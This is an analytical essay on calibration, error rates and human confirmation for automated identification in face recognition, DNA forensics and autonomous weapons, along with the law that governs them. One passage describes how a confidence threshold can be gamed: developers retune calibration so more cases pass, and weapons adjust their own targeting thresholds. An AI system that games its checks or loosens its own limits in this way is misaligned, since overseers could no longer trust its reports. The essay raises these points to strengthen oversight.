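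Sari argues that a machine follows the rule on doubt if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. Whether that level is high enough is a matter of the machine's design and does not depend on a human applying the rule. People must still check when that is feasible and they would be more reliable than the machine. Sari makes an exception when the military disadvantage of the delay would far outweigh the added protection.

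The ICRC takes a stricter view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It holds that before activating an autonomous weapon, people must judge whether every strike it might make is lawful. It also says nobody can reduce a decision about a person's status to numbers in a target profile. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to fire it. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

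Sari replies that if people had to complete every legal assessment before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and that the ICRC does not go that far. The objection is fair for the Harpy, because the signal it detects is also what makes the radar a target. The ICRC has the better argument when the target is a person. A weapon may match a figure to its profile of an armed man with 99.9% confidence but have no information about whether he is surrendering, so a threshold for the match does not settle whether he is a lawful target.

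Even for vehicles, whether a detection is reliable enough to act on depends on where the weapon is used. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, imagines a drone that recognises 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes 10% of school buses for armoured vehicles. A detection has an LR of 9.9. If the drone encounters equal numbers of each, the odds are about 10 to 1 that a detected object is an armoured vehicle. If there are ten buses for every armoured vehicle, the odds are about even. Armoured vehicles would have to outnumber buses by about 100 to 1 to reach the bar of 999 to 1.

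Trumbull suggests flying the drone at night and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, neither of which requires better recognition software. The drone would then meet fewer buses, which raises the prior odds, and any bus it did hit would probably be empty, so a mistake would do less harm.

### Authority that shrinks with confidence

In *Military AI*, a 2026 opinion article, the independent researcher Oktenli proposes that a system should automatically lose authority when it becomes less reliable. The decision would pass to a person if the system's calibrated confidence fell below what the stakes require, or if the case lay outside the range of situations testers had validated it for. Oktenli objects to showing an operator a bare "87%", because the number looks the same whether or not anyone has tested the system on such cases. He wants buyers to write the requirement into contracts,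 where auditors could verify it.

The thresholds in the worked example already deal with falling confidence. The condition about tested situations is a separate safeguard, needed because a system may report 99.95% confidence for an image unlike any in its tests. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that a rule for abstaining can use any available information, including the input itself. A face recognition system could therefore abstain because a face is only 14 pixels wide, whatever the match score. Similarly, a Patriot battery might have switched out of auto-fire mode before it launched at Nathan White's Hornet if its designers had made it do so whenever no other radar could confirm a missile track.

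The system can give up authority only if it detects that something has changed. It cannot detect a change in the prior odds from the images alone, so an operator would have to supply those odds and keep them up to date. Designers also have to decide what the system does if nobody answers, for example because an enemy has jammed the radio link. The presumption of civilian status favours holding fire for a drone that hunts vehicles, but a ship that holds fire against an incoming missile might be lost.

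### Objections to a numerical threshold

Any decision to act on uncertain identifications implies a ratio between the harm of acting on a wrong identification and the harm of failing to act on a correct one, even if nobody writes it down. Israeli officers reportedly accepted 90% accuracy for Lavender's list, though the army denies using the system in this way. If we consider just the people on the list, this makes sense only if killing someone with little or no connection to an armed group is less than nine times as bad as sparing a militant. Many people would refuse to put a number on a life, but stating the ratio at least lets others dispute it.

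Rough estimates of harm are often enough to apply the formula. When the posterior odds cannot exceed 100 to 1, acting without a check that would settle identity is better only if the harm of a wrong action is less than about 101 times the burden of the check. Few people would put the harm of a wrongful killing as low as 101 times the cost of an analyst's time. A more serious problem is that the formula adds up harms to different people, so a large enough benefit to one side can outweigh the death of a bystander who is probably innocent. A minimum like Haque's would prevent this, and the formula could then apply only above that minimum.

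Delay can also do irreversible harm. Suppose that letting a missile through and shooting down a friendly aircraft would each do 1,000 units of harm, and that p is the probability that the target is a missile. If the crew has no time to check, it should fire if p is above 50%. Now suppose that another radar reading would identify the target with certainty, but that a real missile would have a 10% chance of striking before the reading arrived. The expected harm is 100 × p from waiting and 1,000 × (1 − p) from firing at once, so firing at once is better only if p is above 91%. If a real missile had a 50% chance of striking first, the threshold would be 67%.

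Nine of the eleven targets (82%) that Patriot batteries engaged in the 2003 campaign were missiles. A crew that knew only this should have waited if the risk of waiting was 10% and fired if it was 50%. Whether to act quickly therefore depends on how dangerous it is to wait, which someone has to estimate. Police can seldom argue that waiting is too dangerous when an arrest is based on a face match, and they certainly could not in Robert Dillon's case, where the file lay untouched for six months.

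People can also game a fixed threshold. If a contract lets a system act alone above 99.9%, a developer can adjust the curve that turns scores into probabilities until more cases pass, and few tests include enough extreme scores to expose the change. Commanders can also get more cases to pass by overstating the harm of missing a target or by loosening the definition of a target. Enemies who learn the threshold can disguise their vehicles just well enough to fall below it. Some weapons may even change the threshold themselves. Sari warns that a system that adjusts its own target profiles or required level of certainty as it learns blurs the line between applying a human's legal judgement and replacing it.

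Independent testers could make it harder to tune a system to the test by using cases the developer has never seen and counting errors only among those on which the system would have acted. To support a claim of no more than one error in 1,000 such actions, they would need about 3,000 actions without an error. The threshold may still need to vary. Sari calls the search for a fixed one "misconceived" because the right level depends on the target and the risk. But a commander who can choose the threshold after seeing the target can justify almost any strike. If the armed forces decided in advance how heavily to weigh a mistaken strike against a missed target for each type of mission, the threshold could still differ between missions, and investigators could later check each strike against the weighting that applied to it.

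## Does human confirmation catch false identifications?

A human check catches some of a machine's false identifications, but often far fewer than the reviewer's own accuracy would suggest. Suppose a machine and a reviewer each wrongly match two different people 1 time in 100. If their mistakes were independent, as with two independent DNA tests, both would wrongly match the same pair only 1 time in 10,000. But if the reviewer accepts half of the machine's false matches, the combined error rate is 1 in 200.

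The combined rate is the machine's false positive probability (FPP) multiplied by the share of its false matches that the reviewer approves. The table assumes a machine with an FPP of 1 in 100 and a reviewer who approves 90% of true matches. The likelihood ratio (LR) of an approval is 90% divided by the share of false matches the reviewer approves.

| Share of the machine's false matches that the reviewer accepts | Combined FPP | LR of the reviewer's approval |
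|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 90 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 9 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 1 in 111 | 1 |

A reviewer in the last row approves true and false matches equally often, so the approval is no evidence that a match is true, even though the case file would show that a person had confirmed it.

### Why people and machines fall for the same faces

A reviewer's mistakes are unlikely to be independent of the search's, because when the right person is missing from the database, the search returns the stranger who looks most like him. Fingerprint searches have the same problem. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI matched a print to the wrong man. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, attribute this error partly to the remarkable similarity of the two prints, a similarity the computer could find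 only because it searched tens of millions of prints.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) measured how well people can tell a person from such lookalikes. For each of several hundred Australian passport applicants, commercial software picked the eight most similar faces from more than a million passport photographs. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or say that none of the faces matched.

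Untrained people judged 47.6% of the eight-face lists correctly. Passport officers who check such lists at work did no better, at 48.1%, and their years of service made no difference. Seven specialist examiners with much more training reached 69.1%. Students with no time limit in an earlier experiment were right on only 45% of the lists for adults, so the time limit does not explain the poor results. Errors were about as common when the applicant was not on the list, and each of those errors meant choosing a stranger. Choosing among eight faces differs somewhat from approving one, but it seems realistic that a reviewer would accept half of a machine's false matches.

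People and face recognition software differ somewhat in which faces they rate as similar. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, compared the two on 160 pairs of photographs. For pairs that showed the same person, people's average ratings correlated at about 0.5 with the software's scores. For pairs that showed different people, the correlation was 0.3 to 0.4, though there were only 16 such pairs. The average ratings of separate groups of people correlated at about 0.9 with each other. A second human reviewer is therefore likely to misjudge the same pairs as the first.

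An accurate machine also makes its reviewers' job harder, because people miss a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants missed 25% of the mismatches when half of the pairs showed different people, and nearly half of the mismatches when only a tenth did. False matches could be much rarer in practice. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent.

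### What the reviewer knows about the case

Contextual bias is the influence of information irrelevant to the comparison itself, such as a suspect's confession. Its best-known test with DNA comes from *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011), which uses the records of a gang rape case in Georgia. One attacker had agreed to testify against other men in return for a lighter sentence, but state law required evidence to corroborate his testimony. The analysts in the case reported that the men he named, who denied taking part, could not be excluded as contributors to a DNA mixture from the victim.

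Dror and Hampikian gave the same data on the mixture to 17 analysts at an accredited government laboratory, along with the DNA profiles of the victim and three suspects. The analysts received the technical details they needed but were not told about the plea deal. For one suspect, 12 analysts concluded that the evidence excluded him, four called it inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original finding.

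The 17 colleagues followed the same guidelines but reached three different answers, which is good evidence that reading a mixture involves subjective judgement. It is weaker evidence of bias, because nobody randomly assigned which analysts heard about the deal, and the original analysts may have differed from the 17 in other ways. One of the 17 reached the original conclusion without knowing about the deal, so the original analysts might have too. Dror and Hampikian acknowledge that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from real casework and stress that the result applies to mixtures, not to clean profiles from one person.

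Later papers tend to drop these cautions. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites the study as showing that analysts reached different opinions if they knew about the plea bargain. It also cites a stronger test, in which Dror and Charlton gave fingerprint examiners prints that the examiners had already judged. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements when told that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

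Stewart and Kukucka ran an experiment with 149 members of the public. Participants compared a robber's face, taken from security footage, with three candidates whom a face search had supposedly found. All three were lookalikes. The researchers randomly described one as a repeat offender, one as having been in prison during the robbery and one as a former member of the US Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51% picked the supposed repeat offender, about twice as many as picked either of the others.

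A criminal record may be relevant to whether someone committed a robbery, so it belongs in the prior odds, but it cannot show whether two photographs are of the same face. If it also makes the reviewer more confident in the match, whoever decides the case will count it twice. A record that should multiply the odds of guilt by 5 could then multiply them by 25.

### What the reviewer sees of the machine's answer

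Automation bias is similar, except that the influence comes from a machine. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were, and told some of them about an earlier decision attributed to either a computer or a person. The decision swayed the volunteers equally in both cases. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the computer's decision had more influence when the faces were masked, which made the task harder.

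In Carragher and Hancock (2022), *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, participants compared pairs of faces with help from a simulated automated facial recognition system. They often failed to correct the system's errors, even on pairs that people normally find easy, and they also overruled many of its correct decisions. They were more accurate than people without help but less accurate than the system alone.

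Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants decided whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a system they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final decision. On their own, they were right on about 63% of the pairs they saw for two seconds and 68% of those they saw for ten. With the system's answer, they were right on 78% and 80%. They changed their decisions more often after the shortest viewing (17.7% of pairs) than after the longest (14.8%).

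The system was wrong on six pairs, which gave participants 774 chances in total to correct it. In 138 of these, they started with the right answer and abandoned it. They did so in a third of the cases where they had been guessing, but in only 7% of those where they had been sure. Hua and colleagues expected people to accept more of the system's errors when they had less viewing time, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment included only two system errors at each viewing time, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

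Displayed confidence scores had a mixed effect in another part of Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, where the three candidates had randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. People thought the candidate with the top score looked most like the robber, rating his resemblance 4.2 out of 7 on average, against 3.2 for the candidate with the lowest score. But when they had to pick out the robber, they chose the three candidates almost equally often.

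Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, used lists of 50 faces, as Italy's police system does. Displaying similarity percentages made no significant overall difference to the accuracy of 180 participants, and telling people to ignore them did not help. When participants saw one face at a time and the right person was absent, they picked a stranger 24% of the time without percentages and 52% of the time with percentages and an instruction to ignore them. However, each group had only 20 people, and the percentages seemed to do no harm when people saw many faces at once.

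A candidate's position in the list may influence examiners more than its score does. Dror and Wertheim sent thousands of candidate lists to 23 working fingerprint examiners, who believed they were doing ordinary casework. The researchers moved the matching print up or down the list, changed its score, or left it out. The scores had no measurable effect on the examiners, but the order did. When examiners identified the wrong print, it was more likely to be one near the top, even when the right print was further down.

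Showing people the software's similarity score can reduce false matches. Mueller and colleagues showed one group of Londoners the score and another only the verdict, "match" or "mismatch". Both groups were equally good at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, but those who saw only the verdict became more willing to say "match", so they wrongly matched different people more often. Those who saw the score relied less on the software when its score was close to the decision threshold. Because the software made no mistakes, the experiment could not test whether a score helps people catch them.

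### Approving a strike

People who approve military targets face similar pressures with higher stakes. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical commander whose screen shows a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike, and the legal adviser has 30. An allied country supplied the software, and the commander has never met the analysts who prepared the case.

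Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that human oversight of an autonomous system creates a false sense of security. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that operators often cannot see how a system reached its output or how unreliable it is. It also argues that an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot use the resulting lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. This legal argument is persuasive because the army could have chosen a slower method.

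These three sources rely on cases and general research, and none includes an experiment on people approving targets. The face matching studies are a reasonable guide to how people treat a machine's answer, but not to the error rate for a strike, because most participants were untrained and had nothing at stake. Trained officers might take more care, or they might have more reason to trust a system their own superiors had chosen.

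### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

One remedy is to examine the trace before seeing the suspect's profile. Dan Krane of Wright State University and ten colleagues proposed this for DNA in 2008 and called it sequential unmasking. The analyst decides which values in a mixture belong together, then opens the suspect's profile. A 2015 version, co-written by Dror, requires the analyst to write down the conclusions before seeing the profile. A face reviewer could do the same by listing the features visible in the camera image before looking at any candidate.

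In *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, Gibb and Riemen (2023) describe a Dutch fingerprint service that already works this way. They explain that an examiner who starts with the clear database print may look for its details in the smudged one and find some that are not there. The case for the remedy is strong, because examiners can hardly fit their reading to a profile they have not seen. But the evidence is mostly indirect. Dror and Hampikian recommended sequential unmasking without testing it. Sequential unmasking also cannot help much with a true lookalike, whose visible features do match the image.

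In a blind second review, the second person doesn't know what the first decided, so that decision can't influence them. Howard and colleagues' result supports this practice, since people gave as much weight to another person's decision as to a computer's. But blind review does not make the two reviewers' errors independent. Suppose half of a machine's false matches are obvious, and each reviewer accepts 10% of them, while the other half are close lookalikes, and each reviewer accepts 90%. One reviewer accepts 50% overall. Two reviewers both accept 1% of the obvious ones and 81% of the lookalikes, or 41% overall, rather than the 25% expected if their errors were independent. Starting from an FPP of 1 in 100, the second reviewer lowers the combined rate from 1 in 200 to only about 1 in 244.

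Hiding the machine's score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement combines ideas that seem to have developed in stages. Stewart and Kukucka credit some fingerprint examiners with the proposal to hide scores and shuffle the list, and quote Gibb and Riemen's wording. Gibb and Riemen are more tentative, saying that the Dutch service "considers a strategy to remove the score and shuffle" the list and that the strategy needs more research. Concern about how fingerprint searches affect examiners is older, and Dror and Wertheim cite a 2010 paper by Dror and Mnookin as the main earlier discussion. The rule of recording a judgement before seeing more information comes from sequential unmasking.

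The experiments support shuffling the list more strongly than hiding the score, since Dror and Wertheim found an effect of order in real casework but no effect of scores. They also suggest that when the reviewer sees the machine's answer, a score is better than a bare verdict. Recording a judgement first has limits. Hua and colleagues' participants did so and still abandoned correct answers after seeing the machine's wrong ones. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only verdicts became readier to say "match" even before seeing the machine's answer, because they had learned from earlier pairs what to expect.

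Still, recording a reviewer's first judgement preserves an objection that would otherwise be lost. If an organisation treats a recorded "no" as a reason to stop, the reviewer's later change of mind does no harm. An auditor can also count how often reviewers drop their objections and how often those objections were correct.

Planting known false matches is the most direct way to measure how often reviewers accept them. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding similar-looking people who died before the crime, so anyone who picks one has certainly made a mistake. White and colleagues suggest planting known true matches, which would show how often reviewers miss them. Dror and Wertheim's study shows that an organisation can slip test cases into real work without the examiners noticing.

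Planted false matches have to be as hard to detect as real ones. A reviewer who rejects 100 planted strangers of the wrong age may still accept a close lookalike. A reviewer who makes no errors on 100 well-chosen tests could still accept about 3% of false matches in the long run. Planting also makes false matches more common, and Papesh and Goldinger's result suggests that this should make reviewers more alert, though they may also reject more true matches. In military use, a safeguard would have to prevent anyone from firing at a planted target.

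The most effective way to make the second check independent is to require a different kind of evidence. If a machine has an FPP of 1 in 100, and phone records would wrongly place an innocent person near the scene in 1 case in 20, the combined rate is 1 in 2,000, provided the phone-record errors are unrelated to how the person looks. That is a tenth of the rate with the reviewer who accepts half of the false matches. In the article on The Cove, the legal adviser asks whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". A witness's choice of a lookalike from a photo lineup would not meet that standard, as Robert Dillon's arrest showed.

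No experiment cited here measures how many errors this remedy would prevent. Its support comes from the arithmetic and from cases such as Lukis Anderson's, in which hospital records exposed an error that repeating the DNA test would have missed. The remedy can also conflict with the effort to keep reviewers free of context, since knowing about an alibi can sway a person comparing faces. An organisation can avoid this conflict by having one person compare the faces without knowing about the alibi and another decide what to do given both the comparison and the alibi.

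### When the machine is the better judge

There is a serious case against relying on human confirmation at all, because people sometimes reject correct answers. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, participants were right 65.3% of the time on average alone and 78.9% with the system's help, but the system was right 92.3% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. Mueller and colleagues told participants that their software had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. The software was right on every pair, yet nobody who used it got every pair right. Kahn gives the example of the US Navy, which tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely.

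People and machines can also do better together than either does alone. Hua and colleagues note that researchers have achieved this by collecting the two judgements separately and combining them statistically. This works best when the person and the machine make different mistakes. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, as in most real confirmation procedures, the participants instead had to decide how much weight to give the machine, and they judged this badly.

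This is a good argument against letting an unskilled reviewer replace a better machine's answer, but a weaker one against letting the reviewer stop an action. Accuracy figures weight missed matches and false matches equally, but a reviewer who can only withhold approval can cause missed matches but not false ones. The harm from a missed match may be much smaller.

The figures from Hua and colleagues' experiment give a rough estimate of how much such a reviewer's opinion changes the odds that a reported match is correct. This estimate assumes that half of the pairs show the same person, that the system and the reviewer make independent errors, and that each errs equally often on matching and non-matching pairs. When the system reports a match, the odds that it is right are 12 to 1. The reviewer's approval raises them to about 23 to 1, and an objection lowers them to about 6 to 1. The earlier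 example required odds of 2 to 1 to stop a traveller at a passport gate, so the objection should not change that decision. Even the reviewer's approval is not enough for an irreversible action that requires odds of 100 to 1.

A better reviewer, who approves 95% of true matches and accepts only 5% of the machine's false ones, would raise the odds that an approved match is true from 12:1 to 228:1. An organisation can find out whether a particular reviewer is that good only by testing that person on the machine's own mistakes.

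## Can calibration and human confirmation be required by law?

Lawmakers already require human confirmation for some automated identifications. Rules on calibration are less developed. Most require "appropriate" accuracy or "adequate" reliability without specifying what test results would cause a system to fail.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, as high-risk. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on an identification from such a system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks of a claimed identity, like those at a passport gate.

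The requirement also has a large exception. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities need not follow it where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so a member state can exempt the officers who make arrests. The Act does not require the two checks to be independent either. One of its explanatory recitals allows the system's operator to be one of the two reviewers, and that person has probably seen the machine's score. Even a second reviewer who has not seen the score may give little extra protection when the false match is a close lookalike.

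Article 26(10) is harder to avoid. It forbids police to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a search of recorded images. An arrest is presumably such a decision. Article 5 has a similar rule for live searches, and that rule has applied since February 2025.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the developer must declare that level and the metric used in the instructions. The article does not specify the metric or mention calibration. A developer could arguably comply by declaring how often a search finds people who are in the database, without declaring how often it names the wrong person. Technical standards may close this gap. The Act's logging rules are more specific. The system must record the time of each use, the database searched, the image that led to a match and the people who verified it. An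 auditor would also need to know whether the match was correct.

The duties on accuracy, logging and two-person checks do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Until then, a 2016 directive on police data governs police in the EU. It bans fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal position, unless a law authorises them with safeguards. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

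### American courts, states and police forces

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable seizures, and an arrest requires probable cause. ID Tech reports that S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled on 6 November 2026 in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also refused, at this stage, to give the detective who had identified Osorio qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. Meredith saw good reason to believe that the detective would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he made the identification.

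The ruling only allows the suit to continue, and other courts do not have to follow it. The word "uncorroborated" also leaves room for weak corroboration, such as the photo lineup in Robert Dillon's case.

Several states have similar rules in their statutes. Washington and Maryland forbid police to use a face match as the sole basis for probable cause. Virginia does not let police cite a match in a warrant application at all, though a defendant can use one as evidence of innocence. A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech.

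Virginia's law is unusual because it sets a numerical accuracy standard. The software must have achieved at least 98% "true positives" on a relevant dataset in NIST's tests, with minimal variation between demographic groups. But the law sets no limit on false positives, which rise if a police force uses a lower decision threshold than NIST did.

Washington has a better rule on testing. Before an agency uses face recognition for decisions with legal effects, it must test the system in operational conditions. The vendor must also let outsiders test it for accuracy and for differences in performance between groups, though the law does not set a pass mark.

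Police policies are weaker than statutes, as the arrests in Jacksonville Beach and Florence suggest. A court settlement is easier to enforce than a policy. In 2024 Detroit settled with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a face match. The city agreed that officers would not arrest anyone on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo lineup. The lineup condition directly addresses the problem in Dillon's case.

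### Rules for weapons

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, and developers must test them under realistic conditions. The directive sets no maximum error rate. Officials can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need, and some weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt from them.

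DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Pentagon already applies a standard of meaningful human control in practice, though disjointedly, and should adopt it openly for targeting. The Pentagon has also set up a working group on autonomous weapons, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

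Governments have spent more than a decade discussing rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. On 21 November 2026 they gave an expert group until 2028 to draft an instrument. Jurist reports that the governments put off deciding whether it would be binding.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the proposal to negotiate them. Supporters argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that any new rules must take account of states' defence interests. Israel also opposed a binding mandate, and Britain did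 not join the 50 countries that had called for one in October.

The convention works by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement (Keaten, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the final night. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 in the morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the phrase was gone. Løvold, who works for a group that supports a treaty, thinks supporters should now pursue one elsewhere. Campaigners did this successfully for landmines in 1997, but neither the United States nor Russia joined that treaty.

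Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, as Russia argues, but its rules on doubt include no numerical threshold and no method for testing whether a weapon can follow them.

The drafts for a new instrument go a little further. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, includes testing weapons in realistic simulations and taking measures against automation bias, but mostly as things states "should" do. A July 2026 draft called for target identification to be adequately predictable and reliable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A manufacturer and a critic could easily disagree about what is adequate. The group adopted a final version in September. Løvold calls it heavily watered down, while Human Rights Watch considers it a sufficient basis for negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls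 for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

The scope of the September text is also uncertain. Sari (2026), in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the text covers combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. On a narrow reading, this excludes software like Lavender, whose output a person reportedly approved. An army could then avoid the rules by adding an officer who approves every target in 20 seconds. Sari points out that, on a broad reading, a sensor or an analysis program could count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it can supply data to one.

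### What a calibration rule could demand

A law cannot simply require a developer to ensure that identifications reported as 99.9% certain are right 99.9% of the time, because their accuracy depends on prior odds that the developer does not control. At a likelihood ratio (LR) of 9,000, for example, a match is 99.9% likely to be right if the prior odds are 1 to 10, but only about 8% likely if they are 1 to 100,000.

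A workable rule would therefore require the developer to prove the error rates, and the organisation using the system to justify its prior odds and record them before acting. The table gives invented examples of what such a rule could contain.

| Requirement | Example | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Named test population | Adults filmed by street cameras at night, with faces at least 40 pixels wide | Whether the images in actual use fit this description |
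| Limit at the level that triggers action | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 comparisons between different people pass the threshold, in every listed ethnic group | Errors on test images the developer has never seen |
| Tolerance for stated probabilities | At the declared prior odds, claims of 99.9% are wrong no more than twice in 1,000 | Errors among those claims only, not the average over all claims |
| Retesting | Approval lapses when the model, the threshold or the type of camera changes | Whether the version in use is the version that passed |
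| Logged outcomes | Score, prior odds, other candidates, the reviewer's first judgement and what later evidence showed | A random sample of cases, including those without a complaint |
| Automatic loss of authority | Outside the tested conditions, the system may only pass cases to a person | Whether it does so when given unsuitable images |

The third row is needed because an average such as the expected calibration error can be low even when the most confident claims are often wrong. The logs matter because laboratory tests cannot reveal some errors, such as a mislabelled photograph or an investigator confusing two images.

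A police force that acts on 200 matches a year would need 15 years without a mistake to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its actions are wrong. Forces that use the same system in similar conditions could pool their records to collect enough outcomes sooner.

### How much testing is enough?

Suppose the true false match rate is r. The chance of getting through n independent comparisons without an error is

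(1 − r)<sup>n</sup>

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 comparisons with no errors. A system with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of making no errors in that many comparisons, since (0.9999)<sup>29,956</sup> is approximately 0.05.

A test that allows no errors is hard to pass, even for good systems. The table shows what happens if the rule allows a few errors in a longer test.

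| Errors allowed | Comparisons needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 57% | 99.9% |

A system with half the permitted error rate would fail the shortest test more than three times in four. Longer tests let good systems pass more often without making it easier for bad ones to pass. The rule also has to count every attempt, because a developer could otherwise take several tests and report only the best result. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten separate tests.

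The comparisons must also be independent. Photographs of 246 people can be paired in more than 30,000 ways, but each face appears in 245 of the pairs, so one person who resembles many others could cause a large share of the errors. A tester needs 60,000 people to make 30,000 separate pairs, or 360,000 if the limit applies to each of six ethnic groups. A government with a large collection of passport photographs could do this, but collecting as many poor-quality street images would be much harder.

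Error rates are even harder to establish for weapons. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during about 41,000 coalition sorties. Even if each sortie counts as a trial, that is too few to show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, which would require 63,000 trials with two errors. Simulations can supply more trials, but they prove little about conditions their designers did not think to include.

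### What regulation did for forensic DNA

DNA laboratories have worked under binding rules for decades. In the United States, a 1994 law led to quality standards for every laboratory that contributes to the national database. The standards include regular outside audits and two proficiency tests a year for each analyst. Britain's Forensic Science Regulator had no legal powers when Andrew Rennison investigated Adam Scott's case. Since October 2023 the regulator has had a statutory code of practice, and can order a laboratory to stop work that puts justice at risk.

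Accreditation, in which outside assessors approve a laboratory's methods, did not prevent the error in Scott's case, but the threat of losing it can be powerful. The public crime laboratory in Washington, DC, had to stop testing evidence when it lost its accreditation in 2021, after prosecutors accused its managers of concealing conflicting findings in a firearms case.

Laboratories must also validate a method, or test that it works, before they use it in real cases. But Butler and colleagues found that laboratories published too little about their tests for outsiders to judge how reliable the methods were. A calibration rule would have the same weakness if developers could keep their results private.

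Elimination databases hold the DNA profiles of people who might contaminate evidence, such as laboratory staff and police officers. A database that included factory workers could have shown early in the search that the "Phantom of Heilbronn" was contamination. It would not have helped Scott, whose DNA came from another case. A face recognition operator could keep a similar list of people whose photographs repeatedly come up as false matches.

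Disclosure gives defendants a chance to find errors. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give Francisco Arteaga, a robbery defendant, details of the facial recognition search that had pointed to him, including the software's error rates. In Florida, Willie Allen Lynch did not get enough information to test whether his match was false. But disclosure usually comes after an arrest, and it cannot help a person killed by an autonomous weapon.

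It is unclear how much all this has reduced false DNA matches, because few laboratories have published error rates from before and after the rules. The records have been more clearly useful, since Rennison could establish how Scott's DNA reached the Manchester swab only because the robot had logged the position of every sample. Error rates could be easier to measure for machine identification than for DNA testing, because a tester can run the same software on millions of labelled images without having to disguise them as casework.

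### Secrecy, war and delay

Armed forces will not publish a weapon's error rates if an enemy could use them, but a rule can still require tests by people with security clearance who do not answer to the weapon's developers. The Pentagon has had an office for this since the 1980s, and US law requires the office to report to Congress on major weapons before full production. Such a requirement does little without enough staff to do the tests, and in May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its staff to fewer than 50.

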